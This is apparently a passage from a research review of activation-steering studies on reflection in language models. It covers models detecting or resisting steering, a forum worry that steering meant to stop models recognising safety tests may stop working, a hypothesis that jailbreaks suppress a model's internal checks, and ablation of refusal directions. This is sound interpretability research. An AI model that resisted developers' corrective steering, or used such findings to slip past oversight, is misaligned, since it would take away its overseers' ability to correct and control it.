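Selection could also explain some of the remaining difference. The paper defines a recovery as a response that improved, so the researchers selected the natural texts partly for their success, but they didn't select the new continuations this way. Comparing the new continuations with all the attempts that followed a restart, including failed ones, would show how much of the difference comes from selection.

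These controls leave little evidence that the model has a separate monitor for detecting tampering. The 26 latents may simply help the model recognise that its text doesn't fit the question. They were 4.4 times as active before corrections as in responses that were good from the start, but the good responses contained no off-topic text that could activate them. A fairer comparison would use off-topic responses that the model never corrected.

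In their February 2026 preprint, McKenzie and colleagues described the ablation as evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits". In the later conference version, they no longer claim to have found a clean monitoring circuit. They say in their conference summary that the model's own off-topic text often triggers the restart.

Other experiments provide better evidence that models can detect steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open-weight models can detect an added vector at moderate rates, with no false alarms, through a circuit that base models lack. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts this ability, but examines whether models represent their own internal states or only react to something irregular.

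A model can also detect a disturbance without resisting it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report added vectors, and the best detected 95.5% of them. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often than before the training. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

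### Would resistance make models safer?

McKenzie and colleagues see both a benefit and a risk in resistance to steering. It could protect a model if someone tampers with its activations, and an instruction to watch for drift would be a simple way to strengthen that resistance. But developers also steer models for good reasons, such as making them more truthful, and a model that resists steering in general could undo those changes too.

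The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* warns that the risk will grow as models improve. Its author tried to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author is particularly concerned about steering that stops models from recognising safety tests, because developers could come to depend on it. But this was a small test with a simple method, and the author suspects larger models may just store facts more robustly.

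McKenzie and colleagues tested only harmless, irrelevant topics. If off-topic text triggers most recoveries, models may recover much less often from steering that keeps the text on topic. Body positions are obviously out of place in an answer about probability, but a slightly more honest answer wouldn't look like a mistake. The researchers' decision to leave out abstract latents is also consistent with this.

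*VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from doubt, and the effect showed no sign of wearing off. It added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, which removed 99% to 100% of the detectable doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph. Even Llama-3.3-70B recovered from ordinary steering in fewer than one in 25 responses, so its resistance would be a weak defence and, for now, a small obstacle.

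### Do "reasoning features" track reasoning?

Researchers often find latents for reasoning by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. The two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, so a latent could separate them by responding to words like "wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders are prone to learning such latents because their training penalises using many latents at once.

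In a simplified model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount of strength from every component of an activation and removes any component weaker than that amount. Suppose the word "wait" contributes one component of strength 1. The rest of the reasoning has the same overall strength but varies across 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2, the component for "wait" keeps a strength of 0.8, while about 95 of the other 100 disappear. The autoencoder therefore preserves the word but loses most of what varies from one piece of reasoning to another.

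Ma and colleagues tested real latents in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each latent, they then inserted a few of the words that most activated it into the web text. This alone significantly activated 45% to 90% of the latents. Some of these effects were small, and they counted the strongest result from eight ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely. In their main comparisons, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect.

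For 248 of the remaining latents, Gemini 3 Pro wrote both ordinary text designed to activate the latent and paraphrased reasoning designed not to activate it. It judged that none of the 248 tracked reasoning itself. For example, one latent activated on phrases like "First, I need to determine", even in instructions for assembling a bookshelf, but did not activate on a paraphrase that worked out how to divide 17 candies between two children without that phrasing.

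This test is strict, and working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf arguably involves reasoning too. The results also don't rule out that models represent reasoning across many latents. But they show that a latent can distinguish reasoning text from other text without representing the reasoning.

The same caution applies to McKenzie and colleagues' 26 latents, which also came from comparing two sets of texts. The three that best separated off-topic from on-topic answers have labels about technical definitions, acknowledgements sections and document formatting. These automatic labels can be wrong, but the ablation shows only that the latents affect restarts, not that they represent noticing a mistake.

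### What does a count of "Wait" measure?

Ma and colleagues point out that steering with a latent for the word "wait" can make a model write that word more often, and the text that follows may then look more reflective. The latent would appear to control reflection although it represents only a word. This is a problem for studies that measure reflection by counting such words, as Ward and colleagues did, or by the probability of the next word, as Cheng and colleagues did. Fang and colleagues selected latents by the words they promote, but also had other models judge whether the behaviour changed.

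Steering a model toward the word "Wait" can still start a real check, because what it generates next depends on the words before it. McKenzie and colleagues' control shows how strongly a model can respond to text already in its context. But counting occurrences of "Wait" doesn't show whether a check happened.

Researchers could also steer a model towards reflection while banning "wait" and similar words. Yu and colleagues found that models can recheck their work under such a ban. If steering still made them recheck more, the vector would have to do more than make those words more likely.

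## Is suppressing reflection easier than inducing it?

Whether reflection is easier to suppress than to induce depends on what researchers measure. The claim that it is easier to suppress comes from an August 2025 experiment that measured how often two small models got the right answer despite a planted mistake. In larger reasoning models, a push towards reflection usually changes the length of an answer more than an equal push away from it. But pushes towards reflection also damage the text at lower strengths than pushes away do, and they raise accuracy less than pushes away reduce it.

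### One word after a flawed solution

Chang and colleagues used problems with flawed solutions from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*. In one problem, a robe takes 2 blue bolts of fibre and half as many white ones, and the task is to find the total. The flawed solution has the right number of white bolts, 1, but gives the total as 2. The researchers added a single word or symbol to the end of the solution and let the model continue. The Qwen model answered 2 after "Answer", but after "Wait" it added 2 and 1 and answered 3.

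The tests used the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B. The added text was a cue to reflect, a symbol with no relevant meaning, or a cue to answer straight away. The table shows the percentage of grade-school problems each model got right.

| Added text | Purpose | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | Cue to reflect | 36.0 | 58.7 |
| "Alternatively" | Cue to reflect | 47.0 | 68.4 |
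| "Check" | Cue to reflect | 36.3 | 53.7 |
| End-of-text marker | Neutral | 32.8 | 25.2 |
| # | Neutral | 28.1 | 32.7 |
| % | Neutral | 27.8 | 42.8 |
| "Answer" | Answer now | 3.7 | 15.7 |
| "Result" | Answer now | 7.1 | 20.6 |
| "Output" | Answer now | 4.6 | 7.9 |

On average, Qwen got about 40% right after a cue to reflect, 30% after a neutral symbol and 5% after a request to answer. Gemma averaged about 60%, 34% and 15%. The paper gives Gemma's average for the reflection cues as 58.6%, but the three entries for those cues average 60.3%.

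The results behind the averages vary a lot. Gemma did much better after a percent sign than after the end-of-text marker, although both were meant to be neutral. The cues also don't always work as intended. In a problem about selling duck eggs, Qwen continued "Wait" with "2 seconds for the answer" without ever giving an answer.

### Does the vector represent reflection?

Chang and colleagues' main steering vector is the difference between the mean activations at the three reflection cues and at the three "answer now" words. They also built vectors between the neutral symbols and each of the other two groups.

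They then used the vectors to search the models' vocabularies for new reflection cues. They measured how each candidate word changed the activations compared with the "answer now" words, and checked whether this change pointed in the same direction as the reflection vector. For comparison, they picked words whose input embeddings (the vectors a model looks up before its first layer) were close to those of the original cues.

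Qwen answered correctly 43% of the time on average after the five words listed for the reflection vector, compared with 28% after the five chosen by embedding. The embedding method picked words that merely resemble "wait", such as "Await" and the programming term "ConfigureAwait". In Gemma, the averages were closer, at 57% and 53%. The search also found "Oops", after which Gemma got 70.3% right, more than after any of the original cues.

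However, some of the words that worked best have nothing to do with reflection. Qwen did better after "Then" (46.2%) and "Meanwhile" (39.9%) than after "Wait". The embedding method had picked "Furthermore", and Gemma did as well after it as after "Wait".

The planted mistakes may explain this. In all four problems printed in the paper, the flawed solution leaves out part of the last calculation, such as adding the white bolt. A model can get these problems right by continuing the calculation, without noticing the mistake. Accuracy in this experiment may therefore partly measure whether the model keeps working, and the vector may partly represent continuing rather than stopping.

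### The steering results

In the main test, Chang and colleagues added a vector in a single layer, only at the added word. They repeated this for different layers and plotted the accuracy for each. They used the grade-school problems and problems about predicting what Python functions return, both with planted mistakes.

Steering towards reflection generally raised accuracy and steering away from it generally lowered it, and the falls tended to be larger than the rises. Steering towards reflection was also consistently less effective than writing a reflection cue after the flawed solution. The abstract calls suppression "considerably easier" than stimulation, which is a stronger claim than the results section's statement that inhibition "tends to have a larger effect". The paper compares the two directions by their accuracy curves and doesn't give an average effect for either.

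The pushes had different starting points, so the curves aren't directly comparable. The researchers tested two pushes in each direction, and the accuracies in the table above show roughly how far each could be expected to move the score. The figures below are for the grade-school problems.

| Added text | Steering towards | Room for change, Qwen | Room for change, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text marker | Reflection cues | +7 points | +35 points |
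| "Answer" | Neutral symbols | +26 points | +18 points |
| "Wait" | "Answer now" words | −31 points | −44 points |
| End-of-text marker | "Answer now" words | −28 points | −11 points |

If every vector had the same effect as the words it came from, Qwen's accuracy would rise by an average of 16 points and fall by an average of 29, so the falls would look larger even if steering worked equally well in both directions. For Gemma, the average changes would be almost equal, at 26 and 27 points, so this problem can't explain a difference in its results. Chang and colleagues also report that accuracy doesn't change linearly along the direction, which makes the effects of steering from different starting points harder to compare.

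The scoring rule is another weakness. A response counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which favours longer responses because they contain more numbers. For instance, after the end-of-text marker, Qwen responded to the robe problem with a numbered list of five questions before answering 3. The label of the third question alone would have counted as correct. The rule could therefore exaggerate both the gain from pushing a model to continue and the loss from pushing it to stop, so it doesn't clearly favour either direction.

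The experiment also suppresses more than reflection. In the printed examples, a model that reads "Answer" usually writes a single number and stops. A vector built from such cases pushes the model to end its reasoning, and because the text already contains a wrong answer, the model usually repeats it. By contrast, a reasoning model steered away from reflection can skip its checks and still solve the problem.

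The mistakes also came from the dataset rather than from the models. Earlier experiments showed that models often miss errors in their own work that they would catch in someone else's, so the results may not carry over to self-correction. Chang and colleagues chose planted mistakes because these are easier to control, and say their findings still need testing on larger models and other data.

Chang and colleagues also suggest that attackers could suppress reflection to get around a model's safeguards. They argue that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content, often disable the model's internal checks by forcing it to respond immediately. They didn't test this with harmful requests, so it remains a hypothesis.

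### Experiments that steer in both directions

Three other groups have steered reasoning models both towards and away from reflection. Yan and colleagues used their reflection vectors, Cheng and colleagues used a direction between doubt and confidence, and Venhoff and colleagues used a backtracking vector. The table compares their results with the original claim.

| Experiment | What changed | Model | Towards reflection | Away from reflection | Equal strengths? |
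|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Accuracy with planted mistakes | Qwen 3B, Gemma 4B | Smaller rise | Larger fall | Yes, but from different starting points |
| Yan and colleagues | Tokens, GSM8K | Distilled Llama 8B | +124% | −35% | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues | Tokens, GSM8K | QwQ-32B | +52% | −22% | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues | Tokens, GSM8K | Distilled Qwen 14B | +185% | −33% | Yes |
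| Cheng and colleagues | Chance of a backtracking word | Olmo 32B | +36 points | −22 points | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chance of a backtracking word | Qwen 32B | +42 points | −22 points | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chance of a backtracking word | Distilled DeepSeek 32B | +40 points | −34 points | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tokens after a proposal | Average of the three | +2,511 | −1,323 | No |
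| Venhoff and colleagues | Share of text that backtracks | Three distilled models | Rose in all three | Fell in all three | Vector added or subtracted |

In the reasoning-model experiments that report figures, the increase in reflection is larger than the decrease. Venhoff and colleagues chart their results without listing values and don't claim that either direction worked better.

Yan and colleagues' results are the most extensive. They steered three models at strengths of +0.48 and −0.48 on GSM8K, MATH-500, three multiple-choice subjects and a set of programming problems. In all 18 combinations of model and test, length rose by a larger percentage than it fell.

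Percentages exaggerate this difference because length can rise by more than 100% but can't fall by more than that. A fairer comparison treats doubling and halving as changes of the same size. By that standard, pushing towards reflection still had the larger effect in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception was QwQ-32B on high-school computer science, where the two effects were nearly equal.

The difference also held for all three models on both GSM8K and MATH-500 when the negative push was twice as strong as the positive one. On GSM8K, for example, the distilled Llama model wrote 1,981 more tokens at +0.48 but only 775 fewer at −0.96.

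The distilled Qwen model had the largest increase in length, and most of that increase must have come from responses that reached the right answer. The model still got 94.84% of the GSM8K problems right. Some of the extra length could come from responses that never end, since each response could run to 8,192 tokens. But even if all the wrong answers had come from responses that ran to that limit, they would have added only about 350 of the roughly 2,430 extra tokens.

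Length is still an indirect measure of reflection. Yan and colleagues also counted reflection steps in two of the models on GSM8K, and the count fell steadily as they steered further away from reflection. But if these steering vectors also carry other signals, as Hu and colleagues warn, steering towards reflection might lengthen ordinary reasoning too.

### What happens at equal strengths?

Cheng and colleagues chose a separate strength for each direction and model, so their figures for length need correcting before the two directions can be compared. The push towards confidence was three times as strong as the push towards doubt for the Olmo model, and five times as strong for the distilled DeepSeek model. The two strengths were equal only for the Qwen model.

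They also report results at other strengths, which allow a fairer comparison. The table shows the average change in length after proposals where the model had originally kept reasoning, and the change in accuracy across all tested proposals.

| Model | Strength | Tokens, towards doubt | Tokens, towards confidence | Accuracy, towards doubt | Accuracy, towards confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
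| Olmo | 0.1 | +1,018 | −647 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Olmo | 0.25 | +3,472 | −1,282 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Olmo | 0.5 | +11,672 | −1,742 | −5.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | 0.1 | +602 | −284 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen | 0.25 | +2,183 | −618 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen | 0.5 | +19,624 | −473 | −41.2 | −3.2 |
| Distilled DeepSeek | 0.1 | +1,877 | −751 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Distilled DeepSeek | 0.25 | +7,740 | −1,239 | −7.0 | +0.4 |

At every strength, pushing towards doubt lengthened the text by more than pushing towards confidence shortened it. The headline averages of +2,511 and −1,323 understate this difference because the pushes towards doubt were weaker in two of the three models. However, the largest increases are poor evidence of extra reflection, because accuracy also fell steeply, which suggests broken text. The results at a strength of 0.1 are more informative, since accuracy barely changed but length still rose more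 than it fell.

The chance of a backtracking word needs a different correction because it was already too low to fall much at final proposals, which made up about half of the proposals tested. At final proposals, doubt raised the chance by more than 40 points in every model, while confidence lowered it by at most 15.

At the other proposals, where the model had kept reasoning, confidence had a larger effect than doubt. Confidence lowered the chance of a backtracking word by 36.5 points in the Olmo model, 37.4 in the Qwen model and 51.8 in the distilled model, while doubt raised it by 30.2, 29.2 and 32.6 points. So the larger overall effect of doubt on the next word comes entirely from the final proposals. Confidence may have had the larger effect at the other proposals partly because models already followed them with a backtracking word more than half the time, which left more room for the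 chance to fall than to rise.

The choice of vector also matters. When Cheng and colleagues steered the Olmo model with the commitment direction, which they built from final and non-final proposals, suppression had the larger effect. Suppressing reflection lowered the chance of a backtracking word by 30 points, while inducing it raised the chance by 26. At a strength of 0.25, suppression made the text 695 tokens shorter and induction made it 516 tokens longer. Because the model and the proposals were the same, the difference between suppressing and inducing can't be a fixed property of the model.

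In some experiments, suppression may be about as easy as induction. Du and colleagues describe the effect of their "detailed" direction on length as linear within the range of strengths they used, which would mean that steering equally strongly in either direction lengthens or shortens the text by similar amounts.

### In what sense is suppression easier?

Yan and colleagues' length results contradict the original claim, but some of their accuracy results support it. The table shows both for the distilled Llama model at strengths of +0.48 and −0.48, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

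| Test | Length, towards reflection | Length, away from reflection | Accuracy, towards reflection | Accuracy, away from reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +124% | −35% | +0.16 | −0.63 |
| MATH-500 | +50% | −22% | +0.92 | −1.52 |
| Professional accounting | +34% | −20% | +0.8 | −3.1 |
| High-school computer science | +44% | −15% | +0.7 | −4.6 |
| Formal logic | +35% | −23% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
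| HumanEval (programming) | +26% | −15% | +1.22 | +2.85 |

On the first five tests, the model lost more accuracy when it reflected less than it gained when it reflected more. The differences on GSM8K and MATH-500 are small enough to be due to chance, but those in accounting and computer science are much larger. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern, but they measured only accuracy. Pushing towards reflection might have changed length more than pushing away from it did.

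The pattern is weaker in Yan and colleagues' two larger models. On MATH-500, the distilled Qwen model lost 1.26 points and gained 0.42, while QwQ-32B lost 0.48 and gained 0.02. On GSM8K, neither model's accuracy changed by more than about 0.3 points in either direction, and the slight changes came from pushing towards reflection.

A larger drop in accuracy is also an odd way to measure how easy suppression is. It would suit an attacker who wanted the model to miss its mistakes. A developer who wants shorter answers still needs them to be correct, so they would call suppression easy if it removed reflection without lowering accuracy. QwQ-32B comes closest to this.

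Suppression has a clearer advantage in that researchers can steer the model harder before it breaks down. At a strength of 0.5, the Olmo model lost 5.2 points of accuracy when steered towards doubt and none when steered towards confidence. The Qwen model lost 41.2 points towards doubt and 3.2 towards confidence. The distilled DeepSeek model lost 7 points at only 0.25 towards doubt, but kept its accuracy at 0.5 towards confidence. A small push towards doubt can add more text, but the range of usable strengths is narrower.

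The type of model may matter too. Inducing reflection had the larger effect only in reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which already reflect often. Neither of Chang and colleagues' models is a reasoning model. Ward and colleagues' vector made a reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model it was built from. Inducing reflection may therefore be harder in models that rarely reflect, but these models also have little spontaneous reflection to suppress. Chang and colleagues' models are also smaller than the reasoning models and were tested on planted mistakes instead of their own, so the contrast can't be attributed to the type of model alone.

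## Why might suppressing and inducing reflection differ in difficulty?

Much of the apparent difference comes from how researchers measure it, because a score near its minimum has much more room to rise than to fall. Some of it may come from reflection itself, since a model can stop reflecting with one decision but needs several correct steps to fix a mistake. Similar asymmetries appear outside reflection. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) cites earlier work which found that models are often easier to steer one way along a dimension than the other.

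### One decision to stop, many steps to correct

Chang and colleagues suggest that suppressing reflection mainly means strengthening a "stop" signal, after which the model gives whatever answer it has. To benefit from added reflection, the model has to go back over its reasoning, find the mistake and fix it.

This would make accuracy easier to lower than to raise, but it wouldn't make "Wait" easier to remove than to add, because writing the word is also a single decision. Bas and Novak found a similar divide when they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards 50 behaviours. Steering did slightly better than a prompt for personality traits (90.8 points out of 100, against 87.9) but much worse for impersonating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires knowledge of the person. A tendency to recheck is more like a trait, whereas finding the right answer depends on what the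 model knows and can work out.

Even for accuracy, the explanation predicts a larger effect from suppressing reflection only if the reflection that steering adds succeeds less often than the reflection it removes. Suppose a model reflects on 50% of its wrong answers and fixes 40% of those, so it corrects 20% of its wrong answers. At the same success rate, raising reflection to 70% would raise corrections to 28%, and lowering it to 30% would lower them to 12%. Both changes are 8 percentage points, and a lower success rate would shrink both equally.

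Yan and colleagues' results on MATH-500 fit this assumption. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy gained per 1,000 extra tokens.

| Change in steering strength | Distilled Llama 8B | Distilled Qwen 14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.96 to −0.48 | +6.0 | +3.3 | −0.5 |
| −0.48 to 0 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| 0 to +0.48 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

In both distilled models, extra text improved accuracy less when the model was already writing more. The figures are rough, because accuracy typically varied by 0.3 to 1.2 points between runs and some of the extra text was ordinary reasoning. But diminishing returns would explain why these models lose more accuracy from less reflection than they gain from more. Returns may diminish because early checks catch the easy mistakes and leave the hard ones.

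It's less clear that this applies to Chang and colleagues' models, which did no checking before the researchers intervened. Returns also don't always diminish. When McKenzie and colleagues instructed models to watch for drift, the models made many more new attempts, which were almost as successful as before.

### How much room did each score have?

When Chang and colleagues steered from the end-of-text marker, Qwen's accuracy had room to rise by about 7 points or fall by 28, and Gemma's had room to rise by 35 or fall by 11.

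Suppose steering works equally well both ways and moves each model half the available distance in either direction. Qwen would rise by 3.5 points and fall by 14, so suppression would look four times as strong as induction. Gemma would rise by 17.5 points and fall by 5.5, so induction would look about three times as strong as suppression. Limited room could explain why Qwen falls more than it rises, but it would make Gemma rise more than it falls.

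Measuring accuracy in log-odds doesn't remove the problem. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and they stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, Qwen has 0.3 units of room above and 2.2 below, and Gemma has 1.5 above and 0.7 below.

The printed responses may explain why the two models differ. After the end-of-text marker, Gemma immediately repeats the wrong answer in two of three examples, much as it does after "Answer", while Qwen first writes out steps or questions. For Gemma, the supposedly neutral marker works almost like a request to answer.

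The upward and downward pushes from this marker also weren't matched. The downward vector runs from the neutral symbols to the "answer now" words, but the upward vector runs from the "answer now" words to the reflection cues. Suppose that, along one dimension, the "answer now" words sit at 0, the neutral symbols at 3 and the reflection cues at 5. The downward push of −3 takes the model from 3 to 0, where the "answer now" words are, while the upward push of +5 takes it from 3 to 8, well past the reflection cues. If an activation that far out no longer works like a reflection cue, the upward push would seem weak because it went too far.

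In Cheng and colleagues' study, inducing reflection shifted the models' confidence ratings more than suppressing it did, a clear case of limited room on the scale. Steering towards doubt lowered the ratings by 3.3 to 5.2 points, while steering towards confidence raised them by only 0.9 to 1.2. The researchers point out that the scale stops at 9, so a proposal rated 8 can gain only one point.

The chance of a backtracking word is also close to its minimum at final proposals. The low rate there slightly overstates the problem, because a proposal counts as final only if the model went on to finish. The model may have had a moderate chance of writing "Wait" there and happened not to.

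For proposals before the final one, the starting chance of a backtracking word is closer to 50%, but small differences in it can change which direction looks easier. In the Olmo model, steering lowered the chance after these proposals by 36.5 points and raised it by 30.2. If the chance started at 52%, suppression achieved 70% of the largest possible drop and induction achieved 63% of the largest possible rise. If it started at 62%, the figures are 59% and 79%. The three models' starting rates fell between 52% and 62%, so this comparison can't show which direction is easier.

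Cheng and colleagues' comparison of steering with written sentences comes closer to giving both directions room to change the chance of backtracking. They steered towards confidence only where the model had gone on to write a backtracking word, and towards doubt only where it was about to finish. At half strength, steering towards confidence lowered the chance of a backtracking word by 27 percentage points in the Olmo model, 41 in the Qwen model and 46 in the distilled model. Steering towards doubt raised it by 23, 31 and 30 points, respectively. Suppression therefore had a modest advantage for the next word, although the two directions may still not have had equal room.

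### Does the floor explain the length results?

In Yan and colleagues' tests on GSM8K and MATH-500, length rose by more than it fell even when doubling and halving count as equal changes. Logarithms show by how much:

size of change = |ln(length with steering / length without steering)|

The table applies this to their results at strengths of +0.48 and −0.48. The last column divides the upward change by the downward one.

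| Model and test | Towards reflection | Away from reflection | Ratio of log changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 2.24 times as long | 1.55 times shorter | 1.9 |
| Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 2.85 times as long | 1.50 times shorter | 2.6 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 1.52 times as long | 1.28 times shorter | 1.7 |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 1.50 times as long | 1.28 times shorter | 1.7 |
| Qwen 14B, MATH-500 | 1.75 times as long | 1.31 times shorter | 2.1 |
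| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 1.33 times as long | 1.16 times shorter | 1.9 |

The output limits can't explain the upward advantage, because they could only have held it down.

However, total length includes text that isn't reflection. A model still has to solve the problem after it stops rechecking, so its answers can't shrink to anywhere near zero tokens. On MATH-500, reflection made up 35.9% of the distilled Llama model's roughly 4,000 tokens, or about 1,440. Steering towards reflection added about 2,020 tokens. If all of those were reflection, the amount of reflection grew to 2.4 times the original. Dividing the original amount by 2.4 would remove about 840 tokens, close to the 877 that steering away from reflection actually removed.

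On this assumption, inducing and suppressing reflection were about equally effective on MATH-500. On GSM8K, the same calculation predicts a reduction of about 310 tokens, but the actual reduction was 563, more than the total length of the model's reflection. Inducing reflection could therefore change total length more than suppressing it does, even if reflection itself were no easier to induce than to suppress.

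The assumption can't be entirely right, because steering away from reflection also shortened other steps. Yan and colleagues don't break down the text added by steering towards reflection, so we can't tell how much of it was rechecking.

Changing the probability of continuing by the same amount in either direction could also lengthen a response more than it shortens it, because the model decides whether to continue after each answer it proposes. If it continues with probability q each time, it proposes 1/(1 − q) answers on average, which is 5 when q is 80%. Raising q by 10 percentage points doubles the average to 10, while lowering it by 10 points only reduces the average to about 3.3.

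### Does the text work against the push?

Chang and colleagues steer the model at one word, in one layer, and leave that word in the text. Steering doesn't change the word's activations in lower layers, and the model can still use these when it processes later tokens. Steering therefore works against the word's own effect, whether reducing reflection after "Wait" or increasing it after "Answer". This could explain why steering was weaker than writing a different word, but not why one direction should be easier than the other.

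The flawed solution could explain the difference in difficulty. It ends by stating a wrong answer, so stopping there fits the text better than reconsidering, which may make reflection easier to suppress than to induce. If this is the reason, the difference should shrink when the solution stops before giving an answer.

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of steering a single token fades. Steering one token towards confidence changed the next word much more than it changed the share of runs that finished soon afterwards. The effect of continuous steering doesn't fade this way, which may be one reason studies that use it find large changes in length.

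Steering at a single token can nevertheless be enough to induce a behaviour that lasts. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, steered Llama 3 8B Instruct towards refusal at the first token of its response to "Why is the sky blue?" The model refused to answer, and without further steering, the activations at later tokens tended to stay in the region typical of refusals. Once the model has begun a refusal, the text it has already written makes it more likely to continue refusing. Reflection could continue in the same way after "Wait", but the researchers didn't test it.

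### Is it easier to steer towards a default?

A model may also be easier to push towards what it usually does. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found this pattern when steering the language of models' responses. The study used seven models from four families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, it identified a direction that separates two languages and scaled the push by the distance between them, so the same strength moved an activation equally far towards either language.

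An output counted as a success if it was mostly in the target language and not too repetitive. The table shows the success rates across all layers and strengths tested.

| Model and languages | Towards English | Away from English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, English and Chinese | 51.8% | 28.8% |
| Llama 1B, English and Chinese | 46.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen 9B, English and Chinese | 82.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 8B, English and Chinese | 36.5% | 13.7% |
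| Gemma 12B, English and Chinese | 34.5% | 20.9% |
| Granite 8B, English and Chinese | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 2B, English and Spanish | 44.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama 1B, English and Spanish | 35.9% | 20.2% |

Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight comparisons, but between Chinese and Spanish, neither was consistently easier to steer towards. So the difference seems to depend on English rather than on steering in general. Steering with equal strength in a random direction had little effect where Srivastav made the comparison. In one English-to-Chinese test, the language direction made 99.4% of the output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction.

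Srivastav removed the language direction from the last layer of the smallest Qwen model while the model was responding in Chinese. The Chinese share of the text dropped from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the model fell back on English without being steered toward it.

If a model's default behavior matters for reflection too, suppression should be easier in base models, which rarely reflect, and induction should be easier in reasoning models. Chang and colleagues' results differ from Yan and colleagues' in roughly this way, though the two studies also differ in other respects.

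Cheng and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this explanation. Steering towards doubt changed the next word most at a final proposal, where the model stops by default. But they measured how far the model moved, while Srivastav measured how often it reached the target. A model steered away from its default has plenty of room to move, so the steering can look easy by the first measure and hard by the second.

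Finlayson and colleagues offer a possible reason defaults are easier to reach. They moved activations along circles, passed each point through several layers, and measured how quickly the output changed. In some regions, which they call basins, the layers bring nearby activations closer together, so a small disturbance makes little difference. English, Chinese and Greek had separate basins, and the English one was the largest. On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, and it fails if the push is too small or too large.

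Suppose the basin for stopping runs from −10 to 2 and the basin for reflecting runs from 2 to 5, with typical activations at 0 and 4. A push of 3 would induce reflection by moving the activation from 0 to 3, or suppress it by moving the activation from 4 to 1. A push of 6 would still suppress reflection, since it moves the activation from 4 to −2, but it would fail to induce reflection because it moves the activation from 0 to 6, past the reflecting basin. Suppressing reflection would therefore work over a wider range of push strengths than inducing it.

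This would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that models tolerated stronger pushes towards confidence than towards doubt, and the possibility that Chang and colleagues' upward push went too far. Overshooting seems to be a problem in language steering too. On web text, Finlayson and colleagues lowered the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% to 6.6% by setting the steering strength separately for each activation so that it landed in the Chinese basin.

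None of these studies mapped basins for reflection. Du and colleagues found that steering changed length almost linearly, with no jump at a boundary, although averaging over many responses could hide one. Stronger steering towards confidence may also do less visible damage because it ends the reasoning sooner, leaving less text in which errors can appear.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can give different results. If any one of several signals can make a model reflect, adding one is enough to induce reflection, but removing one leaves the others. If successful correction needs several steps, blocking one step is enough to prevent it.

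When McKenzie and colleagues ablated 26 latents, the model still made most of its new attempts, so other signals must also trigger them. But Lee and colleagues stopped a puzzle-solving model from verifying its answers by disabling only a few attention heads. It may therefore be easier to make a model start reflecting than to prevent it from doing so, while the reverse may be true of successful correction.

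In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested adding and removing refusal directions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted an intervention as successful only if the response stayed coherent. For harmful requests, a single direction was enough to induce refusal when added and suppress it when removed.

Suppression was harder, however, when the directions came from refusals of harmless requests, which the researchers obtained by instructing a model to refuse. In the Llama model, adding more than about three such directions brought little further improvement, but removing as many as five failed to suppress refusal. In the Qwen model, removing them changed the refusals but also damaged the text.

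The comparison was uneven, however. Wang and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for adding directions but used a default range of layers for removing them. They added directions while the model answered harmless questions with no instruction to refuse. Most of their removal tests used prompts with an explicit instruction to refuse, which worked against the intervention.

Chang and colleagues suppressed reflection by adding a vector that points the opposite way from the one that induces it, so the difference between adding and removing a direction can't explain their result. Yan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Venhoff and colleagues used the same method. All four studies test whether adding a vector is sufficient to increase or decrease reflection, but none shows whether the model's reflection normally depends on that direction.

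### Evidence that promotion works better

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared promoting useful parts of a model's activations with suppressing unhelpful ones in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They steered individual numbers within the activations, which they ranked by how consistently each one differed between examples with right and wrong answers. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three commonsense tests.

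| Method | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70.5% | 70.8% | 50.9% |
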